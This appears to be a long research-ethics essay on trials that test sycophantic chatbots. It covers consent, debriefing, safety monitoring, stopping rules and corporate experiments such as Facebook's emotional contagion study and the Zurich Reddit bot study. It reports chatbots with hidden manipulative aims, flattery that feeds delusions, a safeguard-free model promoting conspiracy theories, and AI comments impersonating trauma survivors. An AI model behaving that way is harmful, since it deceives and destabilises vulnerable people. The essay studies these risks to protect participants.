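A more specific warning can have a much larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After its third reply, about half of them began to see labels on manipulative messages. They could open a message to see the manipulative phrase, how it might be influencing them and what the chatbot stood to gain. The beliefs of people who saw labels moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points for those who saw none, a reduction of 78%.

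This difference determines how large a trial must be. By the inverse-square rule for sample sizes, a warning that shrank the effect from 10.9 points to 9.1 would require about 1.4 times as many people:

(10.9 ÷ 9.1)² ≈ 1.4

Labels that shrank the effect from 15.3 points to 3.3 would require more than 20 times as many participants. Researchers can tell everyone at the start that the chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong, but if they point out each instance as it happens, they won't learn much about what sycophancy does.

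A team that fears even the general warning could measure its cost in a pilot on minor quarrels, where concealment does little harm. It would randomly assign people to an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, and separately to a warning or no warning. Then

effect lost to the warning = (agreeable − neutral, without warning) − (agreeable − neutral, with warning).

The agreeable chatbot might make unwarned people 1 point surer that they were right, as in the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, but make warned people only 0.8 points surer. The warning would then have removed a fifth of the effect, and the researchers could keep it in the main trial and recruit more people to detect the smaller effect.

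### When a participant loses the capacity to consent

A participant can fully understand the risk when she enrolls and no longer understand it three weeks later. If she has come to believe that the chatbot chose her for a mission, she will see no reason to stop, and reminding her that she can leave will not help. By the time Ms. A reached the hospital, she believed that ChatGPT was testing her. A participant with a similar belief might think a message from the researchers was part of the test.

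Clinicians usually judge capacity to consent by asking whether a person can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her, reason about her options and state a choice. In a chatbot trial, appreciation is the ability participants are most likely to lack. A participant might explain correctly that one version of the chatbot agrees with people even when they are wrong, then add that it agrees with her because she is right. She would pass a quiz on the consent form, so an interviewer has to ask what she thinks is happening in her own conversations.

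Research on schizophrenia shows why a diagnosis cannot replace this assessment. For *Patient and Psychiatrist Ratings of Hypothetical Schizophrenia Research Protocols* (2002), 59 patients with schizophrenia, nearly half of them in hospital, considered four imaginary studies. In the two riskier ones, patients would go without medication for several days or might receive a placebo. The patients rated these two as more harmful and were less willing to join them. They made these distinctions whatever their symptoms or level of functioning. Seventy psychiatrists rated the same studies similarly, though they considered the safer ones less harmful than the patients did.

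The patients were not typical of people with schizophrenia, because their psychiatrists had referred only those they already considered capable of deciding. Even in this group, only 68% believed they had schizophrenia, though 95% said a doctor had told them so. Someone can evidently weigh the risks of a study well without recognizing her own illness. Similarly, a participant who sensibly decided to join a chatbot trial may still be unable to tell that she is getting worse.

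Willingness to take part is also a poor guide to capacity to consent. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Accept or Refuse?*, asked 34 outpatients with schizophrenia about joining hypothetical studies. Those who accepted the riskiest study did not differ detectably in symptoms or insight from those who refused, although younger and better-educated patients refused more often. The study was small and could have missed a real difference, but it gives researchers no reason to judge how ill patients are by whether they agree to take part.

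Researchers studying psychedelics have a closer version of the problem, since they give people drugs that can change beliefs and impair judgment for hours. *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry* (Caporuscio, Poppe and colleagues, 2025) reviews many works that question how far people can consent to an unpredictable change in their own outlook. Others discuss what staff should do if a patient wants to leave while still under the influence, or who should decide for a patient who can't. Several recommend "enhanced consent", with requirements designed for these drugs. In a chatbot trial, a participant's judgment may deteriorate gradually, with no staff present.

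In a trial that lasts weeks, researchers should ask for consent more than once. A ten-minute call each week would be a better check than having participants click "I agree" again, which would achieve little. The caller would ask what the participant has been discussing with the chatbot, whether she still wants to continue and what would make her stop. For 200 people over four weeks, that is 800 calls, or about 133 hours of work. The caller should not be someone whose job depends on keeping participants in the study. Both arms need the same calls, because questions about the chatbot may make people more skeptical of it.

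### Permission to intervene

At enrollment, while participants are well, researchers can ask each participant what they may do if she later seems to be losing touch with reality. She might permit them to switch off the study's chatbot, call someone she trusts and arrange for a clinician to see her, even if she objects at the time. Some psychiatric patients similarly write down, while they are well, how they want doctors to respond if they relapse.

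This permission should only let researchers stop a participant's exposure, not prolong it. If she seems unwell and asks to leave, they must let her leave, then try to get her help. The trusted contact can't agree to keep her in the agreeable arm, because staying offers her no benefit. The form she signed also doesn't let researchers hospitalize her against her will, which remains a matter for clinicians and the law.

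The psilocybin trial described by Ching and colleagues already requires each participant to name a contact. In a chatbot trial, researchers should speak to this person before the first session, explain what changes might be worrying and give them a number to call at any hour. Participants should also name a second person, because someone who becomes paranoid may come to believe that her husband is plotting against her. Researchers should tell participants in advance what they would disclose to these contacts. A contact needs to know that the participant may be unwell and needs help, but usually doesn't need to read what she told the chatbot about her marriage.

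Researchers who have advance permission to contact a participant's family will sometimes do so by mistake. A stranger could call a participant's mother about her daughter's mental health when the daughter only has unusual religious views or is writing a thriller with the chatbot's help. A clinician should therefore talk to the participant first whenever there is time. Researchers should also explain this risk clearly beforehand so that people who find it unacceptable can decline to join.

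### Whether debriefing can undo a belief

Researchers who mislead people usually promise to undo the effects afterward. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of that promise. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. Participants had consented knowing that some information might be inaccurate, and an MIT ethics committee had classed the studies as exempt from full review.

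In the first study, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then debriefed these participants. First, participants read that the chatbot might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked to a new chatbot that had the full text of the earlier conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the study. The second study, with the ordinary GPT-4o, had a similar result.

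One participant began 49% sure that the government controls people's behavior by spraying chemicals from aircraft, was 99% sure after the first conversation, and was 10% sure after the debriefing. This shows how well an immediate correction can work, but a belief that moves so far twice in one sitting is very different from a delusion.

There are other reasons for caution. The team measured belief only straight after the debriefing, so nobody knows whether it rose again the next day. Participants had just read that the chatbot had probably misled them, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In an exploratory analysis, the chatbot also increased belief in conspiracy theories it hadn't discussed, and the researchers didn't measure those beliefs again after the debriefing. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes, whereas a participant in a month-long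 trial could tell her friends about a belief, or act on it, long before anyone corrected it.

Firmly held beliefs are harder to change. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues studied believers who were, on average, about 80% sure of a conspiracy theory. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a chatbot lowered their average confidence to about 66%. Of those who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of people who talked to a chatbot about something else. That is impressive for one conversation, but most participants still believed the theory afterward.

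It is also uncertain how long such corrections last. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments run in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Talking to a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events. One to two months later, participants were less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories, but only in some analyses.

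The debriefing's content makes a large difference. In the first experiment for *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points when the chatbot presented evidence, but by only 3.8 when it was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning. In the second, a single message tailored to the participant had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. A form letter about the chatbot's sycophancy would therefore probably be less effective than a page about what the participant came to believe and why it is doubtful.

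A debriefing page is harder to write after flattery than after a false claim about aircraft. If a chatbot told a man that he was right to stop speaking to his brother, it may have said nothing false, and the researchers don't know who was right. In the warning-label trial, Ibrahim and colleagues told participants afterward that the researchers had assigned the chatbot its stance, so its support was not a real judgment of their behavior. That is probably the most honest correction available. But participants had already answered all the questions, so the trial can't show whether the correction changed anyone's mind.

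Debriefing can also do harm. Smith and colleagues found that participants' general trust in AI fell during their study, whether or not they had seen the warning labels. Some loss of trust may be healthy, but a participant who has begun to suspect that people are secretly manipulating her would learn from the debriefing that the researchers had done so. This is a strong reason to tell participants about the risk at the start, so that the debriefing reveals only which chatbot they had.

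Researchers can reduce these problems by beginning the debriefing with questions. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) revealed a chatbot's hidden strategies in stages during an interview, so that the researchers could record what participants had thought of the chatbot before the explanation changed their view. In a sycophancy trial, asking first would also show the interviewer which beliefs need attention. The interviewer and participant could then reread the participant's conversations together, and the interviewer could point out where the chatbot had agreed without good reason, much as Smith and colleagues' labels did during the conversation.

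People who drop out need debriefing as much as those who finish, and perhaps more, since a growing belief may be why they left. Researchers should measure the belief again after the debriefing, a week later and a month later. If it hasn't returned to its starting level, they should offer to pay for the participant to see a clinician.

### A sample consent passage

The passage below is for a month-long trial that compares an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one in healthy adults who have passed a screening interview. A complete form would also cover privacy, payment and whom to contact.

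> This study could harm your mental health. We are comparing two versions of a chatbot, one of which will often agree with you even when you are wrong. We will choose your version at random and will not tell you which one you have until you finish or leave. A chatbot that agrees with you may make you surer of things that are not true. You might become suspicious of people you trust, sleep badly or make decisions you later regret. Some people have lost touch with reality while using chatbots heavily, and some needed hospital care. We do not know whether the chatbots caused this. We cannot promise it will not happen to you, and knowing about the risk may not protect you. We did not design this study to help you. You can stop at any time without giving a reason, and you will still receive your full payment. If you become unwell, you may not realize it, so our staff will read your conversations.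 If a clinician on our team thinks you are losing touch with reality, we may turn off the chatbot and call the person you have named, even if you ask us not to at the time. We will never use your signature to keep you in the study. Afterward, we will go through your conversations with you, but this may not undo every change in what you believe.

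## Monitoring and stopping rules

In the consent passage, researchers promise that staff will read participants' conversations and may turn off the chatbot if someone loses touch with reality. To keep that promise, they must write down in advance what staff should look for, who decides and how quickly. They need separate rules for taking one person off the chatbot, closing the agreeable arm and stopping the whole trial. A participant who has stopped sleeping needs help that day, however well everyone else is doing. Three participants with new delusions may be a reason to close the arm, even if all three are recovering. If nobody read the alerts over a weekend, the researchers should halt every arm until they have fixed the problem.

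### When to take one person off the chatbot

The thresholds in this table are starting points, which researchers should adjust after a pilot study.

| Warning sign | What should prompt action | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| New fixed belief | She states an unlikely idea as fact and cannot say what would change her mind | Pause the chatbot and arrange a clinician's interview that day |
| Rising conviction | Her confidence in a worrying belief rises by 20 points out of 100 and is still up the next morning | Arrange an interview before the next session |
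| Sleeplessness | She sleeps less than four hours | Cancel that day's session, and have a clinician call after a second such night |
| Talk of suicide, self-harm or violence | She says she intends to do it | End the session and call her within 15 minutes |
| Acting on a belief | She plans to resign, confront someone or spend her savings because of it | Pause the chatbot and have a clinician call that day |
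| Runaway use | She keeps trying to exceed the session limit, or spends a night on another chatbot | Pause the chatbot and call by the next day |

Some of these signs can look like enthusiasm. Of the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied, nine had pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of traveling faster than light, and two felt they had to share their discoveries with the authorities. Staff who watch only for fear and suspicion would miss a participant who is delighted by an imagined breakthrough in physics.

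A trial that waits for very heavy use before acting could act too late for many people. Morrin and colleagues called use intensive if it filled most waking hours or involved repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or ran overnight. Only 42 of their 185 reports (23%) described such use, though others may not have mentioned it.

Studies of suicidal thoughts offer the best guide to how fast staff should respond. *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020) surveyed experts on research that tracks people at risk of suicide through phones and wearable devices. Of these experts, 94% said researchers should respond to a sign of imminent risk within 24 hours, and 72% said within 12. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, a worrying answer automatically messaged staff,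 who contacted the participant within 15 minutes. If they got no reply in another 15 minutes, they called the participant's parents.

Researchers running a chatbot trial should aim for the faster standard in emergencies, because they may have caused them. If they cannot staff the phones at night, they should close the chatbot during those hours. The experts in Nock and colleagues' survey split evenly on whether to ask emergency services for a welfare check, and some warned that a police visit could itself be dangerous.

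The same experts strongly opposed removing anyone from a study for being at high risk. That makes sense when researchers only observe, since a suicidal person is no safer if she stops answering questions. But when the study assigns participants to an agreeable chatbot, continuing to use it means more exposure to the possible harm being studied. Researchers should turn off the chatbot for a high-risk participant but keep interviewing her if she agrees. Otherwise, the people most affected would be missing from the data, and the agreeable chatbot would look safer than it is.

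If researchers withdraw a participant because of her symptoms, she should still receive the full payment promised in the consent form, so that participants who need the money have no financial reason to hide their symptoms.

Professionals can misjudge what participants would want staff to do next, which is another reason to ask participants at enrollment. *Schizophrenia patients' and psychiatrists' perspectives on ethical aspects of symptom re-emergence* (2003) asked 59 patients and 70 psychiatrists about an imaginary participant whose serious symptoms returned while he was off medication for a study. Most patients (63%) said doctors should medicate him even if he objected, as did 52% of psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had expected few patients to say so. The patients' answers suggest that many people would accept firm intervention if researchers discussed it with them first.

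### What each kind of monitoring misses

Participants can report a bad night or a new worry that nobody else would notice, but they may not recognize a delusion. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues examined, loss of insight appeared in 22% of first-person accounts and 60% of accounts by someone else. The two sets of accounts describe different people, and those who wrote about themselves may have been less ill or further into recovery. Still, the gap is a good reason not to rely on self-report alone.

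Participants and the people who know them miss different warning signs. Compulsive chatbot use appeared in 21% of first-hand accounts but only 4% of second-hand ones, perhaps because much of it happens in private. Researchers should therefore ask participants about their sleep and chatbot use, and ask their named contacts about changes in the participants' beliefs or behavior.

Software can check every conversation, which staff could not do in a large trial. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study, automated alerts flagged 8% of participants. Clinicians reviewed every alert, and none of these participants met the threshold for a phone call. The pilot excluded higher-risk users, so researchers testing an agreeable chatbot should expect more alerts and more serious ones.

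The workload can still be manageable. Suppose 200 people have one conversation a day for 28 days, and the software wrongly flags 1% of those 5,600 conversations. Staff would have 56 false alarms to read, or two a day.

Missed cases are a bigger problem. The model that Mehta and colleagues used to label chat logs missed about one in five of users' delusional messages. Software has several chances to detect a belief that recurs, unless the software makes the same mistake each time. It also can't detect beliefs that participants leave out of their messages, as someone might after deciding that the researchers are plotting against them.

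A clinician can ask a participant what a belief means to her and whether anything would change her mind. But weekly interviews leave six days between them, and a suspicious participant can hide her beliefs from a clinician too. Questions that make her more skeptical of the chatbot also weaken the effect the researchers want to measure. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* describes a similar problem, where calling participants every time they reported injuring themselves would defeat the study's purpose and might discourage honest reports.

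Unequal contact can also distort the results. Rethinking Clinical Trials, an online guide, warns that when staff have more contact with one arm, a higher rate of adverse events there may reflect more reporting rather than more harm. If alerts led staff to call the agreeable arm more often, they would hear about more bad nights there. Both arms should therefore have the same scheduled interviews, with a clinician who doesn't know which chatbot the participant has, and researchers should compare the arms mainly on those interviews.

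Some researchers choose not to monitor participants during a study. *SIMON*, a study of suicidal thoughts, cited, among other reasons, the lack of an agreed way to judge a person's current risk and the delay before phones uploaded their data. A chatbot trial can avoid the delay by passing every message through the researchers' own system. There is no agreed threshold for delusions either, but that is a reason to have a clinician read the conversations and judge each case.

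In a month-long trial, participants should answer a few questions about sleep and mood before each session. Software should check each conversation before the next one can begin, and a clinician should interview everyone weekly.

### Watching sessions live

Staff can also watch conversations as they happen. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found that most studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot, but clinicians supervised every reply from the therapy chatbot Therabot.

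*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of stereotypes, not flattery, at KAIST, a South Korean university. Twenty students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, who face prejudice in South Korea, spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots produce demeaning remarks about people like them. The team had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Staff watched participants by video, and researchers trained in counseling psychology looked for distress and could end a session. Participants could also stop whenever they liked and still receive full pay.

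One of the 20 participants asked to stop ten minutes early. The others continued for the full 45 minutes, although five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. The team recommended follow-up support for those five. Average distress rose substantially, yet 14 participants said the session was too short. This suggests that wanting to continue is poor evidence that someone is all right, and it would be even weaker evidence with a chatbot designed to please.

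The KAIST study shows that live monitoring is practical for a short session with a few people. It had no unmonitored group, so it can't show whether monitoring prevented harm. Distress is also easier to see than growing conviction.

Watching 200 people for 20 minutes each weekday over four weeks would take about 1,330 hours. Researchers could instead watch only the first few sessions at each new dose and rely on the other methods after that.

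### The monitoring board

Clinicians who assess participants should not know which chatbot each participant is using, though anyone who reads the transcripts may guess. These clinicians therefore can't judge whether one arm is doing worse. A data and safety monitoring board, made up of independent experts, makes that judgment and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) explains that the board is generally the only group that sees results by arm while a trial is running.

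The FDA's draft guidance for drug and medical device trials, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), strongly recommends a monitoring board when participants risk serious harm, such as a hospital stay. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot trial that might cause psychosis. A single case in the arm using the agreeable chatbot can't show that the chatbot caused it, so someone has to compare how often psychosis occurs in each arm.

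The guidance advises against members who have a financial stake in the result or strong views about the treatment. An employee of a chatbot company should not serve, and a psychiatrist who has publicly concluded that chatbots cause psychosis would be more useful helping to design the trial.

A monitoring board that meets every three months is of little use in a one-month trial. For short trials, the FDA suggests planned pauses before each dose increase, or an independent monitor who can act quickly. A chatbot trial that raises the dose in steps could use both, with the monitor reviewing each group's data before the next group starts.

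The board can also recommend a smaller change than closing an arm, such as lowering the dose, tightening screening, or telling participants about a newly discovered risk and asking for their consent again. DeMets and colleagues describe a trial of ketanserin, a drug for circulation problems. Among participants taking certain diuretics, 35 died on ketanserin and 15 on placebo, and the board stopped the trial only for that group. A chatbot trial might similarly find that harm was concentrated among people who had slept badly. DeMets and colleagues advise great caution with such findings, because anyone who checks enough subgroups will find one that looks bad by chance.

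### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Researchers commonly call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a board checks repeatedly and stops the first time it sees such a difference, the overall chance of a false alarm rises with each check. Spotify's *Peeking problem*, a guide to product experiments, puts that chance at around 14% for five checks. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) puts it at nearly 20% for ten.

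Group-sequential boundaries correct for the extra false alarms that repeated looks cause by requiring stronger evidence at each planned look. With ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary, also common, requires very strong evidence early on and nearly the usual 5% threshold at the end. This keeps a board from overreacting to a handful of early cases, but it suits an agreeable arm badly because it makes stopping hardest at the start, when stopping could protect the most people.

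A threshold that varies less between tests is better for detecting harm. *Eating, Sleeping, Consoling for Neonatal Opioid Withdrawal (ESC-NOW)*, a trial of care for newborns withdrawing from opioids, planned to test four times for an increase in seizures, using a significance threshold of 1.79% each time. The researchers chose this comparatively lenient threshold so that the board could stop the trial on reasonable evidence.

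In Bayesian monitoring, researchers calculate how likely it is that the true rate of harm exceeds the rate they agreed to tolerate. Thall (2025), in *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, recommends closing an arm when

Pr(true rate > tolerated rate | data so far) > cutoff.

The cutoff is usually between 0.80 and 0.95. The calculation starts from a prior, which is an assumption about the rate before any data arrive. Thall gives the prior only about as much weight as data from one participant. Researchers then simulate the trial many times to see how often a given cutoff would close a safe arm or a dangerous one. In one of Thall's examples, a 20% rate of severe side effects is acceptable and 40% is not. The rule closes the arm if four of the first eight patients or six of the first 16 have such effects. It would close an acceptable arm 10% of the time and an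 unacceptable one 70% of the time.

No formula can determine the tolerated rate itself. *Eculizumab withdrawal and monitoring in atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome (SETS aHUS)* was a trial of stopping a drug for a rare disease. Its researchers asked patients and carers whether a 12% rate of serious events, twice the rate expected on the drug, was acceptable. Chatbot researchers could consult people who have recovered from psychosis.

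### A worked example

Suppose researchers will tolerate psychotic episodes in 1% of participants, and 100 people will use the agreeable chatbot. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* episodes is

P(*k*) = [100! ÷ (*k*! × (100 − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ.

Adding up these probabilities gives the chance that each rule would close the arm.

| Episodes that close the arm | True rate 1% | True rate 3% | True rate 5% |
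|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 81% | 96% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 58% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 35% | 74% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 18% | 56% |

Stopping an arm after two episodes would close a tolerable arm about a quarter of the time, and its participants would have taken a risk for an unfinished trial. Stopping after five would almost never close a tolerable arm, but would fail to close an arm with a true rate of 5% nearly half the time. No threshold avoids both errors. The stopping rule in the trial protocol *Safety and impact of eculizumab withdrawal* involves the same tradeoff. It had a 10% chance of stopping the trial for harm if the true rate was 6%, 44% if it was 12%, and 93% if it was 24%.

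The best stopping thresholds for the chatbot trial are three or four episodes. Suppose volunteers joined one at a time, and researchers learned what happened to each before the next began. If the true rate were 5%, an average of 2.8 people would become ill under the three-episode rule, 3.6 under the four-episode rule, and five with no rule. Three is the better threshold for an arm that offers participants no benefit, even though its chance of a false alarm is 8%, compared with 2% for four.

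Checking this count more often does not create more false alarms, because the rule depends only on whether the total ever reaches three. But two episodes among the first few people are more worrying than two among 100, and the Bayesian rule accounts for this. With a weak prior centered on 1% and a cutoff of 0.90, the board would close the arm after two episodes among the first 50 people or three among all 100. Checking at both points would raise the chance of closing a tolerable arm to about 12.5%. If the true rate were 5%, however, the board would have a 72% chance of closing the arm after 50 people and sparing the other 50.

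Those 50 benefit only if they haven't started. If all 100 began on the same day, most would have had most of their exposure by the time a third person became ill.

A low count of episodes can also be falsely reassuring. If staff take people off the chatbot at the first warning sign, few may have a full episode, even if the chatbot is dangerous. The board should also count how many people staff remove from each arm, and tolerate a higher rate of removals than of episodes. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, a trial of a procedure for multiple sclerosis, set a tolerated rate of serious adverse events of 4% of participants. Its rule was to consider stopping if seven events occurred with about 100 people enrolled.

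### How much proof of harm to require

Closing the agreeable chatbot's arm after three episodes means acting on weak evidence that the chatbot caused them. Suppose a comparison arm of the same size had none. If the two chatbots were equally safe, chance would still put all three episodes in the agreeable arm one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½).

Boards usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. DeMets and colleagues give the example of a trial of metoprolol, a drug that doctors feared might harm people with heart failure. The board needed a difference of 3.5 standard errors to stop early for benefit, but at first only 2.6 to stop for harm. The case for stopping on weaker evidence of harm is even stronger in a trial of an agreeable chatbot. Wrongly stopping a drug trial can deprive patients of a useful treatment, but participants don't give up any expected medical benefit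 when they lose access to a flattering chatbot.

The main objection is that early stopping protects a few participants but leaves the public exposed. If the board closed the arm after three episodes, a company could correctly say that the result might be due to chance. DeMets and colleagues argue that finding out whether a treatment is really harmful becomes more important when it is already in wide use.

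Early trends can also reverse. In a trial of atenolol after heart attacks, more people in the atenolol group died at first, and the difference would have been just statistically significant if the data had been analyzed only once. The board let the trial continue, and among 16,000 patients the drug cut deaths by 15%. Continuing a trial can instead confirm harm, as happened with vesnarinone, a heart failure drug. An earlier, smaller trial had suggested that it more than halved deaths. The board of a larger trial let it continue after a benefit had become very unlikely, because stopping would not have settled whether the drug was harmful. By the end, 292 of 1,275 patients on the higher dose had died, compared with 242 of 1,283 on placebo.

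The objection is serious, but it doesn't justify keeping people in an agreeable arm. The heart patients had reason to hope the drug would help them, but participants in the agreeable arm would be risking psychosis only to make the evidence more convincing.

Another way to get better evidence is to stop the exposure but continue the follow-up, as a trial of beta-carotene did among smokers and asbestos workers. Lung cancer was 28% more common among those who took the supplement. That increase did not meet the trial's own stopping criteria, but a Finnish trial had just found similar harm, so the board recommended ending treatment, and the trial stopped it 21 months early. The two trials together made a compelling case, and several small chatbot trials could do the same if they defined episodes in the same way.

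A trial that only lowers agreeableness can also run for longer. It adds little risk, so its board could reasonably wait for stronger evidence.

If a board closes an arm for harm, the researchers should promptly tell companies, regulators and the public. A trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats was stopped after 56 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 22 on placebo. Doctors were already prescribing those two drugs, and the FDA alerted them immediately.

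### Leaving the chatbot

The Reddit posts that Do and colleagues analyzed and the final week of Kirk and colleagues' trial both suggest that taking away a chatbot can distress someone who has become attached to it.

Researchers should therefore tell participants the end date at the start and remind them as it approaches. They could also taper use, for example by moving from daily sessions to one every other day, then to two short ones in the last week. The studies of distress give a reason to taper, but they don't show that tapering works better than stopping all at once. Researchers could test this by taking healthy participants who finish a trial and randomly assigning them to taper or to stop all at once.

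Tapering is dangerous if it gives someone who is becoming delusional another two weeks of agreement. Staff should stop her access to the agreeable version at once. If a clinician thinks that losing the chatbot would be worse for her, they could switch her to a version that has the same name and warmth but does not endorse her belief, and taper her use of that one instead. They must tell her about the switch, because someone who thinks the chatbot is testing her could take a sudden change in its personality as confirmation.

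If the board closes the whole arm, staff should call everyone in it that day, starting with those who have already shown warning signs. An email saying that the study has ended for safety reasons could frighten people who are well, and someone with paranoid beliefs might take it as proof that they were right.

The KAIST team gave participants contact details for free counseling for one week, and nobody reported lasting distress. One week was reasonable after a 45-minute task but would be too short after a month of validation. In the reports Morrin and colleagues collected that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months, and a quarter had lasted nine months or more. Those reports probably overrepresent severe cases, but Ms. A relapsed after three months, so researchers should interview everyone at one week, one month and three months. They should follow up for a year with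 anyone who became ill or had to stop using the chatbot early.

The study should also pay for treatment without requiring proof that the chatbot caused the illness, since usually nobody can prove this for one person. Before the trial starts, researchers should secure the money for treatment and arrange for a clinic to see participants within a day. Staff should book the appointment and offer to go along rather than just give out a phone number, because someone who doesn't realize she is ill won't call it. Under a three-episode rule, the budget should cover more than three hospital stays, because other participants may already be getting ill when the arm closes.

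## Companies' experiments on their own users

Technology companies constantly try out changes on some users before releasing them to everyone. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares how they behave, usually without telling them. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer reports in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* (2018) that Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, and that a Facebook user was in about ten at any given time.

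Most experiments that companies run on their users compare details such as page layouts. But a chatbot company can also vary how agreeable its chatbot is, and test this on far more people than any university could recruit, without the screening, consent or monitoring that a university trial would need. OpenAI came close to doing this in April 2025. Critics had already raised many of the same objections to experiments on Facebook, the support service Koko and the discussion site Reddit.

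### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of posts from their friends. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether people pick up emotions from what their friends write. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time someone loaded the feed, each post of the kind their group was meant to see less of had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds left out a similar share of posts at random.

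People who saw fewer positive posts used about 10 fewer positive words and 4 more negative words in every 10,000 they wrote. Hiding negative posts had roughly the opposite effect. These differences were at most 0.02 standard deviations, and word counts are only an indirect measure of mood, so the experiment probably didn't make many people noticeably sadder. But anyone who used Facebook in English could be selected, presumably including people who were already depressed, and a few of them could have been seriously affected without changing the average much.

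Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Two of the three authors were at Cornell University during the study. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its program because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

Facebook and the lead author both apologized after a public outcry (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019, *Unexpected expectations*). The journal's editor, Verma (2014), wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but that its methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

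In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2015) warns of "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution avoids both ethics review and informed consent by handing enough of the work to an unregulated one. A university team could do this by designing a trial of sycophancy and leaving a chatbot company to run it.

### Koko's use of GPT-3

Koko is a nonprofit service where people ask strangers for emotional support. In October 2022, it gave the people answering these requests a bot based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Gizmodo reported that responders could ask the bot for a reply, then edit, send or reject it. About 4,000 people received help this way, in some 30,000 messages.

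Koko's cofounder Rob Morris announced the results on Twitter in *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people* (2023). He wrote that recipients rated the AI-composed messages significantly higher than those people wrote on their own, and that response times fell by half. But he also said that the support "didn't work" once people learned that a machine had written the messages, because "simulated empathy feels weird", according to *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use* by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

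The ratings are weak evidence that the bot wrote better replies, because the helpers decided when to use its drafts and may have done so for easier requests. A high rating also shows only that the recipient liked the message, which is a poor test of whether it was safe for someone in crisis.

Many readers took the announcement to mean that Koko had hidden the AI from people who needed help. According to Gizmodo Australia, Morris replied that Koko had explained the bot when users signed up, and that each message it helped to write included the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". If so, recipients knew much more than Facebook's users did. But it is hard to see how people who already knew could have lost interest when they found out. Morris believed the test was exempt from informed consent requirements anyway. The medical ethicist Art Caplan, quoted in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in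 Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, thought the test was exactly how to set back the use of AI in mental health.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Academics ran the third experiment, on a forum they did not own. Members of Reddit's r/changemyview post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich joined these debates by posting AI-written comments from dozens of accounts. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that people on the team checked the comments for harmful content before posting them.

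The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, someone who worked with trauma patients, or a Black person opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* describes a separate AI system that searched people's posting histories for clues to their age, race, gender, location and politics, to make the comments more persuasive. A draft of the study reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by deltas, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*.

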